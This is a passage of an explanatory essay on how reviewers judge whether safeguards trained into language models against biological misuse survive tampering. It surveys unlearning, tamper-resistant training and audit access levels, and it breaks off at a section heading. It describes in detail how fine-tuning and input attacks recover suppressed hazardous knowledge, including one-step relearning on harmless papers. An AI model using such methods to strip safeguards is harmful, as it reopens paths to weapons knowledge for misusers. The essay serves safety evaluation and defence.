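# Why judging safeguard robustness can require knowing how a model was trained

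## What a safeguard reviewer has to judge, and what the reviewer may be shown

Large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents, learn a lot of science in training, and a small part of it could help someone build a weapon. Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards surround the model, such as a filter that screens users' questions, and others are trained into the model itself. Suppose a developer says that its model will not help with a dangerous biological task, even if someone tampers with it. A regulator, a government institute or a hired auditor then has to decide whether to believe this. The reviewer could ask for the model's answers, the model itself, or an account of how the developer made it, and people disagree about which of these the job requires.

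### How a safeguard gets into a model

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it replies to an input. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model to make it a useful assistant, customers fine-tune it for their own work, and an attacker can fine-tune it to remove a safeguard.

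Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests, or rewards it for declining them. It only makes the model less likely to produce dangerous knowledge, which stays in the weights.

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model further on a forget set (examples of what it should lose) and usually a retain set (examples of what it should keep). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that minimises the sum of two penalties, L = L_forget + α·L_retain. The forget penalty falls as the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) on dangerous text come to resemble those of a novice. The retain penalty rises if its activations on ordinary text drift from the original model's, and the constant α sets how much this penalty counts. Li and colleagues acknowledged that when a model's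 weights are public, their method does not prevent relearning, the return of lost knowledge under further training.

Tamper-resistant training tries to close that gap, commonly by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusting the weights until those attacks gain little. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering in the past several years, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing them.

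The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes text on the dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter from a list of suspect terms and a small model that judged the documents the list flagged.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or can remove it only with significantly more difficulty. The developer in the opening example claims durability in this sense.

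### Measuring dangerous knowledge by proxy

Nobody can responsibly publish a test made of real weapons instructions, so researchers use stand-ins. The usual one is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. The 2024 paper counted 1,520 biology questions; the current set has 1,273. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25%. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP-Bio.

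Li and colleagues tested whether their public questions were a good stand-in for more sensitive ones, using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is encouraging, though it rests on two models and a single unlearning method. The researchers think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that misuse would require, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps.

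The most important inference in judging a safeguard is the one drawn from a low score, and it is less reliable than it looks. A model can score near 25% because the knowledge is gone or because training has suppressed it, and Qi and colleagues found that WMDP scores are sometimes unrelated to whether a model has unlearned a category of weapons knowledge. Middling scores are also ambiguous. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a tampered model that climbs from 25% to 40% may have regained some biology or may only have become better at multiple-choice tests. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Even a perfect set of questions would measure only knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions, about the chemistry part of the same benchmark, that a forced-choice score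 does not directly establish a capability for misuse in practice, and the same applies to biology.

### What a reviewer may see

The present debate over access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI systems could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. The paper calls this black-box access, or more plainly, query access. White-box access, or weight access, lets the reviewer inspect the weights and activations and change the model, including by fine-tuning it. Grey-box access covers the many partial arrangements between these two, such as letting the reviewer see the probabilities behind each word of a reply. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and deployed the system, including methods, code, documentation,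 training data and internal test results. Training information is the part of this that concerns how the model was made.

These labels are still used, but not always for the same things, and sources disagree on where to put fine-tuning, the attack that matters most for judging durability. Casper and colleagues put it under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. A reviewer promised "grey-box access" therefore may or may not be able to fine-tune the model.

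Charnock and colleagues also separate access to the model from information about it, since a company can grant either without the other. For a model with filtered training data, their lowest level of disclosure is a list of excluded topics and sources. The next level adds an estimate of how much dual-use text (text with both harmful and legitimate uses) got through the filter. The fullest level describes the whole data pipeline and lets the reviewer query the datasets under supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes reviewers' access to model internals, training data and internal test results as highly limited, even though European rules now call for "appropriate" access.

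The 2024 paper argued for more access in AI audits of every kind, from discrimination to copyright. It discussed safeguards only briefly, saying that auditors can better judge an attempted fix if they have details such as the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after the fix. Training information is therefore useful, but whether a reviewer can do without it depends on who the attacker is and what testing can prove.

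### What a test can establish

A claim that a safeguard is durable means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do and with what skill, data and budget. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover an hour-long attack or a different set of tools.

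For language models, the main division is between attackers who can only send inputs and attackers who hold the weights. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains why the second group is much harder to contain. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, sees who is using the model and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Attackers can fine-tune it, prune it or alter its activations, with no monitoring and no deadline. Some developers blur the division by letting customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. Theft also blurs it, because someone who steals a closed model's weights gains the same powers as someone who downloads an open one.

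Write *A* for the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, *T* for those the reviewer actually tries, and *s(a)* for the model's WMDP-Bio score after attack *a*. Since every attack in *T* also belongs to *A*,

$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a).$$

The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst result found in testing, and it may be much worse. Suppose a developer claims that no fine-tuning attack costing under $10,000 can raise its model's score above 40%. The reviewer tries five such attacks and gets scores of 27, 29, 31, 33 and 36%. The true worst case is then at least 36%, but it could be 37% or 80%. If a sixth attack, identical to the best of the five except for longer training, would have reached 64%, then the claim was false all along, even though the reviewer made no mistake in the five tests. However many attacks score below 40%, they can't establish the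 claim, because a single untried attack could still score above 40% and refute it.

The reviewer needs a further premise to put an upper bound on the worst case. If there is good reason to think that no permitted attack beats the best of the five by more than three points, the worst case is at most 39% and the claim stands. But this conclusion depends on the three-point margin, which the five scores don't establish.

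Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) state this limit for input-only tests in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, and their experiments show how much such tests can miss. They applied eight unlearning methods to a model that scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, then attacked the resulting models with five techniques that search for inputs and six that alter weights or activations. One unlearning method, ELM, lowered the score to 24%. The best input attack raised it to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%, completely undoing the unlearning. A reviewer with query access and those five input attacks could have reported a worst case of 38% in good faith.

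Che and colleagues propose a partial remedy based on safety engineering, where designers test structures under heavier loads than they will bear in use. If attackers can only send inputs, a reviewer can run a stronger test by tampering with the model's weights. In their experiments, fine-tuning attacks generally recovered more than the best input attacks did, so a model's resistance to fine-tuning is some evidence that it will also resist untried inputs. Attackers can also tamper with an open-weight model, so the reviewer can run a stronger test only by using more time, data or computing power than the threat model assumes they have.

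### Three answers

One view is that a reviewer can judge a safeguard from the model's outputs alone, provided the tests are strong. The argument is that a model causes harm through its outputs, an attacker who can only send inputs sees nothing else, and testing by query puts fewer trade secrets at risk. Google took a similar position in 2021, telling European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues, who report the remark, call it unsubstantiated. Others treat query access as only the minimum a reviewer needs.

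The newest evidence partly supports the outputs view. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits while varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. When the task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. When the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, auditors who saw only final predictions did no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had. Queries helped with the first task because a gap between groups is a property of the outputs, so enough outputs reveal it. Goyal and colleagues did not test durability, but it looks more like the second task because it concerns the outputs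 of models that do not exist yet, the ones an attacker would make by changing the weights.

Others hold that weights are enough, because a reviewer who has them can run the attacks. In principle the argument is strong, since two identical sets of weights respond identically to identical fine-tuning, whatever their histories. Developers use the method themselves. Thinking Machines, an AI company, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an account of its own release, that it could not treat refusal behaviour as a durable safeguard and therefore fine-tuned variants of its Inkling models to see what an attacker could get. In practice, though, a reviewer learns only the outcomes of the attacks there is time to run. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, while people who download an open model can keep trying for years.

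Because of that shortage, a reviewer may need training information. Knowing how a model was trained can help the reviewer choose which attacks to try and so run an adaptive test, meaning an attack designed by someone who knows how the defence works. It can also help supply the missing premise about attacks not tried. If a developer has only trained its model to refuse, the knowledge is still in the weights and a short attack will probably bring it out. If the developer kept nearly all the relevant text out of pretraining, an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which should take more data and more training. Both models might still score 25% on the day of the review. The direct evidence that training information helps is weaker than the argument for it. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with both the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective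 and a team with only query access did not, but the result doesn't show how much the training data alone helped.

A reviewer also needs to know more than that a developer filtered its training data. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found filtering effective in protein models but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. It also reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the large developers who mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A reviewer would need those details to estimate how hard an attacker's task would be. The details can also be part of the recipe, the information that would let a competitor reproduce the model or much of its capability, so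 a company may have a commercial reason to withhold them even when it has nothing to hide about safety.

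## Models that give the same answers but differ once they are fine-tuned

The case for looking beyond a model's outputs depends on the claim that two models can give the same answers but respond differently to the same further training. Two papers from 2025 tested this claim, one by attacking models produced by competing unlearning methods, and the other by training models to agree with each other almost perfectly and then fine-tuning them.

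### Eight ways of unlearning biology

The ELM model that went from 24% to 71% under tampering was one of 65 that Che and colleagues attacked. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and saved eight versions at even intervals during training with each method. They also added one model that another team had already published.

The methods differ in which part of the model's computation they change. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, works on predictions. It minimises

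$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}},$$

where each term measures how badly the model predicts the text in that set. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the dangerous text while keeping it good at the rest. RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, works on activations. A random direction stands in for the novice's activations, and training pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards it. Representation rerouting also works on activations, but it turns them away from where the original model would have sent them, until the two are at right angles. ELM trains the model to write as if it did not know the subject, and TAR is a form of tamper-resistant training.

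The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best version of each of five methods. Fluency is the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
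| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The other three methods ended at 64% or 65% after tampering.

On a test of more than a thousand questions, a reviewer with only query access would get 26% for representation rerouting and 28% for TAR. With the five input attacks, the scores would be 28% and 29%. Gaps that small are about what chance produces, so the reviewer would have to call the two safeguards equally good. A reviewer who could also alter the weights would get 66% for representation rerouting and 36% for TAR.

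TAR's resistance to fine-tuning does not make it the better safeguard, because its fluency had collapsed from 0.78 to 0.12. Che and colleagues, who also read some of its replies, call the resistance unremarkable for that reason. Any reviewer could have seen the collapse from the outputs. But the collapse can't fully explain the resistance, because GradDiff's fluency fell just as far and tampering still raised its score to 67%. To a reviewer with only query access, both models would have looked broken and seemed to have lost their biology knowledge, even though a short fine-tuning run could bring GradDiff's back.

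To weigh forgetting against damage, Che and colleagues give each model an unlearning score. For an original model *M* and an unlearned model *M′*,

$$S(M') = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W(\text{random})}.$$

*W* is the WMDP-Bio score. *U* is general usefulness, a weighted average of MT-Bench (half) and two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval (a quarter each). The numerator is the drop in *W* minus the drop in *U*, and the denominator sets a perfect result at 1. Representation rerouting lowered *W* by 0.44 and *U* by 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, the best of the eight. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38, which gives 0.09, the worst. A tester can get every number in the formula by querying the model before any attack, so the score is a poor guide to durability. The two highest-scoring methods, representation rerouting and ELM, reached 66% and 71%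 after tampering.

The recovery was also fast. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps (updates of the weights), although their appendix lists a few runs of 25 and 50. Fine-tuning raised the score by more than 30 points for every method that had left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised it by more than 25 points, using text from the benchmark's retain set, which contains biology papers without the hazardous material. One update on harmless papers could hardly have taught the model a subject, so the knowledge was almost certainly in the weights already and the low scores reflected its suppression.

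### Using fine-tuning to anticipate other attacks

These results favour weight access over query access. Another part of the same study supports the view that a reviewer with the weights does not need training information. Che and colleagues treated their five input attacks as stand-ins for untried attacks and asked whether tampering results could have predicted how well the five worked.

Mild tampering, such as fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text or pruning the least important weights, tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks did, so it can help a reviewer tell which models are weak. The better of two attacks that fine-tuned on biology text matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, so its result is a cautious estimate of what input attacks might achieve.

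In a stricter test, UK AISI staff ran an input attack that they kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. None of this required knowing how the models were made. Che and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict how well the most successful input attack would work on each model. They tested its predictions on models from an unlearning method left out of the fitting, repeating this for each method, to imitate a reviewer who doesn't know a model's history. Adding tampering results raised the best prediction score from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

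This evidence is limited. All 65 models descend from one Llama model, and most are successive versions from eight training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. For this reason, Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests. Their input attacks were also similar to each other, with success rates that correlated at 0.78 to 0.97, and future attacks may be less similar. When they tried to predict results on a separate UK AISI biology test, most of the correlations became weak.

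The pattern also held less well for refusal training. With only nine refusal-trained models to compare, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five input attacks, though fine-tuning still usually beat those attacks. Tampering success did correlate with that of Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from the testing company Haize Labs, but fine-tuning did not generally beat it. This is a problem for the cautious estimate, because a reviewer would most want it to hold against the strongest input attacks.

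The choice of fine-tuning data can even reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared RMU with NPO, a method that penalises a model for agreeing with the forget set. After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, RMU held up better: it recovered 0.32 to 0.36 of a possible 1 on the forgotten material, against 0.53 to 0.70 for NPO. After fine-tuning on the forgotten subject, NPO held up slightly better, recovering 0.69 against 0.79 for RMU. The study also found that models that resisted input attacks tended to resist fine-tuning on the forgotten subject. This is somewhat at odds with Che and colleagues, who found that the results of mild fine-tuning on unrelated text tracked those of input attacks. A reviewer with the weights still has to choose which attacks to run, and that choice can determine which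 method looks more robust.

### Copying a model that never learned

The unlearned models in that comparison agreed only roughly in their outputs, so a careful enough set of questions might have told them apart. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) largely addressed this doubt in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by making the agreement nearly exact.

Lee and colleagues first trained two models of the same design. The reference model was trained on all the data, including material about a skill they wanted to remove. The oracle model was trained on data without that material, so it is what perfect data filtering would produce. Unlearning methods that work on outputs are in effect attempts to turn the reference model into the oracle. Lee and colleagues then trained the reference model to copy the oracle's outputs, which a real developer could do only after training an oracle.

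A language model's output at each point is a list of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. KL divergence measures how far the student's list, *Q*, is from the oracle's list, *P*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the two lists of probabilities are identical. Suppose the oracle gives each of two words a probability of 50%, while the student gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Training lowers this number by moving the student's probabilities towards 50% each. Lee and colleagues trained the student this way on both wanted and unwanted text until the divergence was close to zero. The student then matched the oracle even in the probabilities it gave to words it would rarely choose, which most reviewers with query access never see.

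Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Lee and colleagues distilled the oracle twice, once into the reference model and once into a model with random starting weights. This gave them three models with almost the same outputs: the oracle, a student that started with the full model's knowledge, and a student that started with none.

The researchers chose to remove harmless skills that are easy to separate from the rest. In the language version, the models had 100 million weights and were supposed to keep English and lose Korean. The reference model trained on about a billion tokens of each language, and the oracle trained only on the English. In the arithmetic version, the models had 300 million weights and were supposed to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division, which appeared both as equations and as short word problems.

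Lee and colleagues then tested relearning by fine-tuning all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps. They repeated this with ten learning rates (the size of each update) and, at every point, counted the result that was best for the attacker. In both versions, the student that started as the reference model regained the skill quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it slowly, at close to the oracle's pace. The paper shows the speeds as curves rather than a single ratio, but the ordering was the same at every learning rate.

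The lead author later offered an explanation in a personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*: most unlearning changes the weights very little, so the structure that supported the skill survives, and further training only has to reconnect it to the outputs. The author acknowledges having no formal argument for why this must be so.

The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that models with near-identical outputs can have safeguards that differ in durability. A reviewer with only query access could hardly have told the two students apart. A reviewer with the weights could have measured the difference directly without knowing how Lee and colleagues had trained the students, because the relearning test needs only the model and some text in the unwanted language. Still, if the developer had told the reviewer where each student's weights had started,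 the reviewer would have known which student to worry about before anyone ran the test.

### Damaging a model to remove a skill

Because the student relearned slowly, a developer without an oracle could try suppressing a skill with an ordinary unlearning method and then distilling the suppressed model into random weights, in the hope of copying its outputs without the hidden skill. Lee and colleagues tried this with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens on unwanted text. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, but the gain depended on how well the suppression had worked. In arithmetic, the model suppressed with MaxEnt had 80% accuracy on wanted problems and 1.3% on unwanted ones. The model suppressed with RMU had 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

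Training a student from random weights is expensive. UNDO, which stands for unlearn, noise, distil on outputs, is a cheaper version that damages the suppressed model without wiping it completely:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *N* is random noise and β is the scale of that noise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model the developer discards. Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, while α = 1 and β = 1 leave only a random starting point. The developer then repairs the damaged model by distillation until it regains at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the wanted tasks. More damage slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as durable as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. It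 needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

The results were weaker on a more realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with WMDP as the target. Relearning slowed down, but the model lost almost 5 points on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the overall trade-off was about the same as that of rival methods. This was probably because they repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train it. Its MMLU score, originally 55%, recovered to 49% with α at 0.25. The score stayed at 25%, the same as random guessing, when α was 0.6, the level that had worked well in the small experiments. Lee and colleagues expect that a company with the original data and more computing power would do better, which is plausible but not shown by their experiments.

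*Bitter Lessons* is more pessimistic and conjectures that no method will remove a skill robustly with little compute, because the skill is spread through weights that also do other work. It allows that suppressing the skill may be enough under a milder threat model. A developer who holds this view could reasonably use ordinary unlearning for a closed model but not rely on it for an open one.

### Evidence from larger models and from theory

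The models that matched the oracle were tiny, and a whole language is easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than a branch of biology is. Later studies using other methods support the central finding, but they do not repeat the oracle experiment on a large language model.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on models with six and seven billion weights. In one set of tests on the smaller model, a common unlearning method lowered accuracy on the text to be forgotten from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the setting. One pass of fine-tuning on that text raised it back to about 77%. They also describe a kind of forgetting that is especially hard to judge from outputs. The model fails at every task, and neither jailbreaks nor worked examples in the prompt recover any ability, but fine-tuning restores its performance. GradDiff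 may be an example, since it ruined the model's fluency but left its biology knowledge recoverable. Lasting removal without harming the model's other abilities was very hard to achieve, and Xu and colleagues identify one case that seemed to qualify.

Two further studies compare models with more closely matched starting points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two unlearning methods at points in training where their scores on the forgotten material were almost identical and their general performance was similar. After the same relearning attack, models trained with one method consistently recovered less of the material than models trained with the other. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) comes closer to the oracle comparison. It found that unlearned models regained far more knowledge in a single pass of fine-tuning than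 a model that had never held that knowledge could learn.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that two models with equal outputs can differ in their outputs after one step of training. In a simple example, each model computes a feature φ from its input and multiplies it by a final weight *w* to get its output. Model A has φ = 1 and *w* = 2, and model B has φ = 2 and *w* = 1, so both output 2. A training step changes *w* in proportion to φ. If the step raises A's weight from 2 to 2.1, it raises B's from 1 to 1.2, so A now outputs 2.1 and B outputs 2.4.

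In the general case, let each row of a table Φ hold a model's features for one input. Dolgova and colleagues take one training step on each example in turn, square the gap that opens between the two models' outputs, and scale it for the size of the step. The scaled gaps add up to

$$\left\|\Phi_A\Phi_A^{\top} - \Phi_B\Phi_B^{\top}\right\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two products. Each product records how similar the model's features are for every pair of inputs. Two models with equal outputs therefore stay equal after every such step only if they see the same similarities among the inputs. The proof covers one update to the final layer with the rest of the model frozen. The experiments beside it used image classifiers, and in these the models whose features differed more from a retrained model's also strayed further from it under relearning.

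Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, found much the same in other image classifiers. One unlearned model scored 0% on the class it was meant to forget and 99% on the rest, as a retrained model did. But its internal representations of the forgotten class were less similar to those of retrained models (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than retrained models' were to each other (0.80). Models with such mismatches also recovered the forgotten class faster under relearning.

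*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues against using the retrained model as the standard. It says researchers should aim at the behaviour they want, because closeness in weights does not guarantee closeness in behaviour, and because a model retrained without the forget set can itself behave badly. This objection is fair, since a model that never read a dangerous document might still piece its contents together from permitted ones. But it doesn't remove the problem of durability, because Lee and colleagues' two student models behaved alike until they were fine-tuned.

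### Where the weights leave a reviewer guessing

A relearning test measures how fast a skill returns, but to interpret that speed, a reviewer needs to know how fast a comparable model would learn the skill for the first time. Lee and colleagues had an oracle to compare with, and Yong and colleagues trained ten models from scratch without the forgotten class. An outside reviewer who has only the finished weights can't build such a model, because that requires the training data and much of the recipe. The developer may have one, or may be able to point to a similar model that never saw the material. Without such a comparison, a skill that returns after 200 steps could mean that it was only suppressed or that the model learns quickly.

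Researchers have tried to measure durability from a model's internals without running an attack, but their measures disagree. Yong and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used centred kernel alignment, a similarity score. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning* tested how stable various measures of forgetting remain after a little further training. On a scale from 0 to 1, centred kernel alignment scored 0.013, while the paper's own measure of how much forgotten knowledge remains encoded in the model scored 0.90. For now, the relearning test is safer evidence than these internal measures.

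The order of training can also matter when it isn't apparent from a model's outputs. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested unlearning on fine-tuned Llama models that had gone through their training stages in different orders. Some pairs gave near-identical predictions on both the material to be forgotten and the material to be kept, but diverged under the same unlearning method. Forgetting was usually hardest when the model had learned the material most recently. A reviewer who knew the order of the stages would have had reason to expect the difference.

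Training information can also help a tester choose a better attack, as Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using a benchmark about invented authors. They made a model unlearn ten of the authors, then tried to recover those authors' names by fine-tuning it on text that did not contain the answers. Questions about other people's names, phrased like the unlearned questions, worked much better than the more obvious choice of other facts about the same ten authors. At one stage of unlearning, the similarly phrased questions restored names after a few fine-tuning steps, while the facts about the ten authors restored none even after many. Recovery also rose and fell during fine-tuning, so a tester who checked only at the end could miss the peak.

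A reviewer who had the weights but didn't know what was in the forget set might well have fine-tuned the model on the related facts, seen no recovery and passed it. With access to the forget set, the reviewer would have seen that its questions followed a fixed pattern. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording those questions in varied ways before unlearning suppressed this kind of recovery, so a reviewer would also want to ask whether the developer had done that.

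## Two tamper-resistance methods retested by outsiders

Unlike most of those unlearning methods, TAR and a related method called RepNoise were claimed to survive fine-tuning. The researchers behind each method released a defended model and the code they had used to test it. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that both defences could fail when outsiders simply repeated the original tests. The weights, code and main datasets were all public, which is rare for the most capable commercial models, so we can ask whether the outsiders needed training information for each finding.

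### Pushing harmful text towards noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, began from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and only routes around them. RepNoise tries to damage the abilities themselves. It minimises

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha L_{\text{noise}} - \beta L_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The first and last terms measure how badly the model predicts harmless and harmful text, respectively, so on their own they would work much like GradDiff. The noise term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise at each layer. If those activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text, so an attacker's fine-tuning would have none to use. The constants α and β weight the second and third terms.

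Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers. A classifier rated the model's replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Six versions of the attack raised the original model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but none raised the RepNoise model's score above 0.13. Without the noise term, five of the six attacks raised the score to 0.64 or more. Extra refusal training gave no protection. RepNoise did little harm to the model's general knowledge, as its MMLU score fell only from 46% to 45%.

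The defence seemed to depend on changes to the model's early layers. When the researchers kept the first ten or so layers fixed while applying RepNoise, the attacks they tried raised the harmfulness score to about 0.73, similar to that of an undefended model.

Rosati and colleagues wrote that stronger attacks with more data could still succeed, and that RepNoise should not yet count as a comprehensive defence. They also reported that it failed when the attacker used a different collection of harmful questions from the one used to build the defence. In the main experiments, the defender had trained on the same examples that the attacker later used, which is the best case for a defender. Further tests with separate examples from the same collection gave similar results, so this overlap probably did not inflate the scores much.

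### Training against simulated attacks

RepNoise changes the model to try to make later fine-tuning fail, while TAR (tampering attack resistance) includes fine-tuning in the defence itself. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) built TAR in two stages in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

The first stage is an ordinary unlearning method. It assigns each token a fixed random direction and trains the model until its activations on dangerous text point in those directions. A second loss term preserves the model's predictions on harmless text. This stage alone lowers the model's WMDP-Bio score to 27%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks then raise it to an average of 62%.

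The second stage makes the result harder to undo. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and checks at several points how well the attacked copy predicts text it has not seen. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less, and repeats the whole cycle 750 times. In symbols, the second stage looks for weights θ that solve

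$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here *a*(θ) is the model after a simulated attack *a*, and *A*<sub>train</sub> is the set of attacks the developer simulates. The first term averages, over those attacks, a loss that is low when the attack has failed. The second term penalises damage to the model's harmless abilities, and the two λs set the balance between the terms. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation, so the method treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the adjustment at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

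Tamirisa and colleagues chose an *L*<sub>TR</sub> that rewards uncertainty, so that after an attack the model spreads its predictions as evenly as possible over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. In their simulated attacks, this eventually kept the attacker from making progress at any step. They found that a more obvious choice, making the attacked model predict dangerous text as badly as possible, produced a model on which an attacker's errors rose sharply during the first few steps and then fell back to a low level.

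Tamirisa and colleagues reported strong results for TAR, which averaged 31% on WMDP-Bio across 28 test attacks, some of them far longer than the simulated ones. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%, and a model unlearned with RMU averaged 58% after the same attacks. They claimed that the safeguards held for thousands of fine-tuning steps. TAR also reduced general knowledge, lowering the MMLU score from 67% to 55% with subjects close to biology left out. A version of TAR for refusals did much worse. In the revised paper, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time after tampering, against 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. RepNoise did no better than ordinary refusal training in the same comparison, although it was tested on an older Llama model.

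Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR held up unevenly against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common, less compute-intensive method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. They attribute the uneven results to TAR's sensitivity to the kinds of attack it simulates. All six attacks simulated for biology updated every weight in the model.

One of their own experiments shows how strong that sensitivity is. Earlier versions of TAR had broken down under attacks that combined harmless and dangerous text. After such an attack, a model trained without simulated versions of it scored 59%, while a model trained with one scored 30%. This is encouraging for developers, who can patch a known weakness. It also makes the list of simulated attacks one of the most useful pieces of training information about TAR for a reviewer, because the list indicates which attacks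 the model was not trained to resist.

### Running the same attack five times

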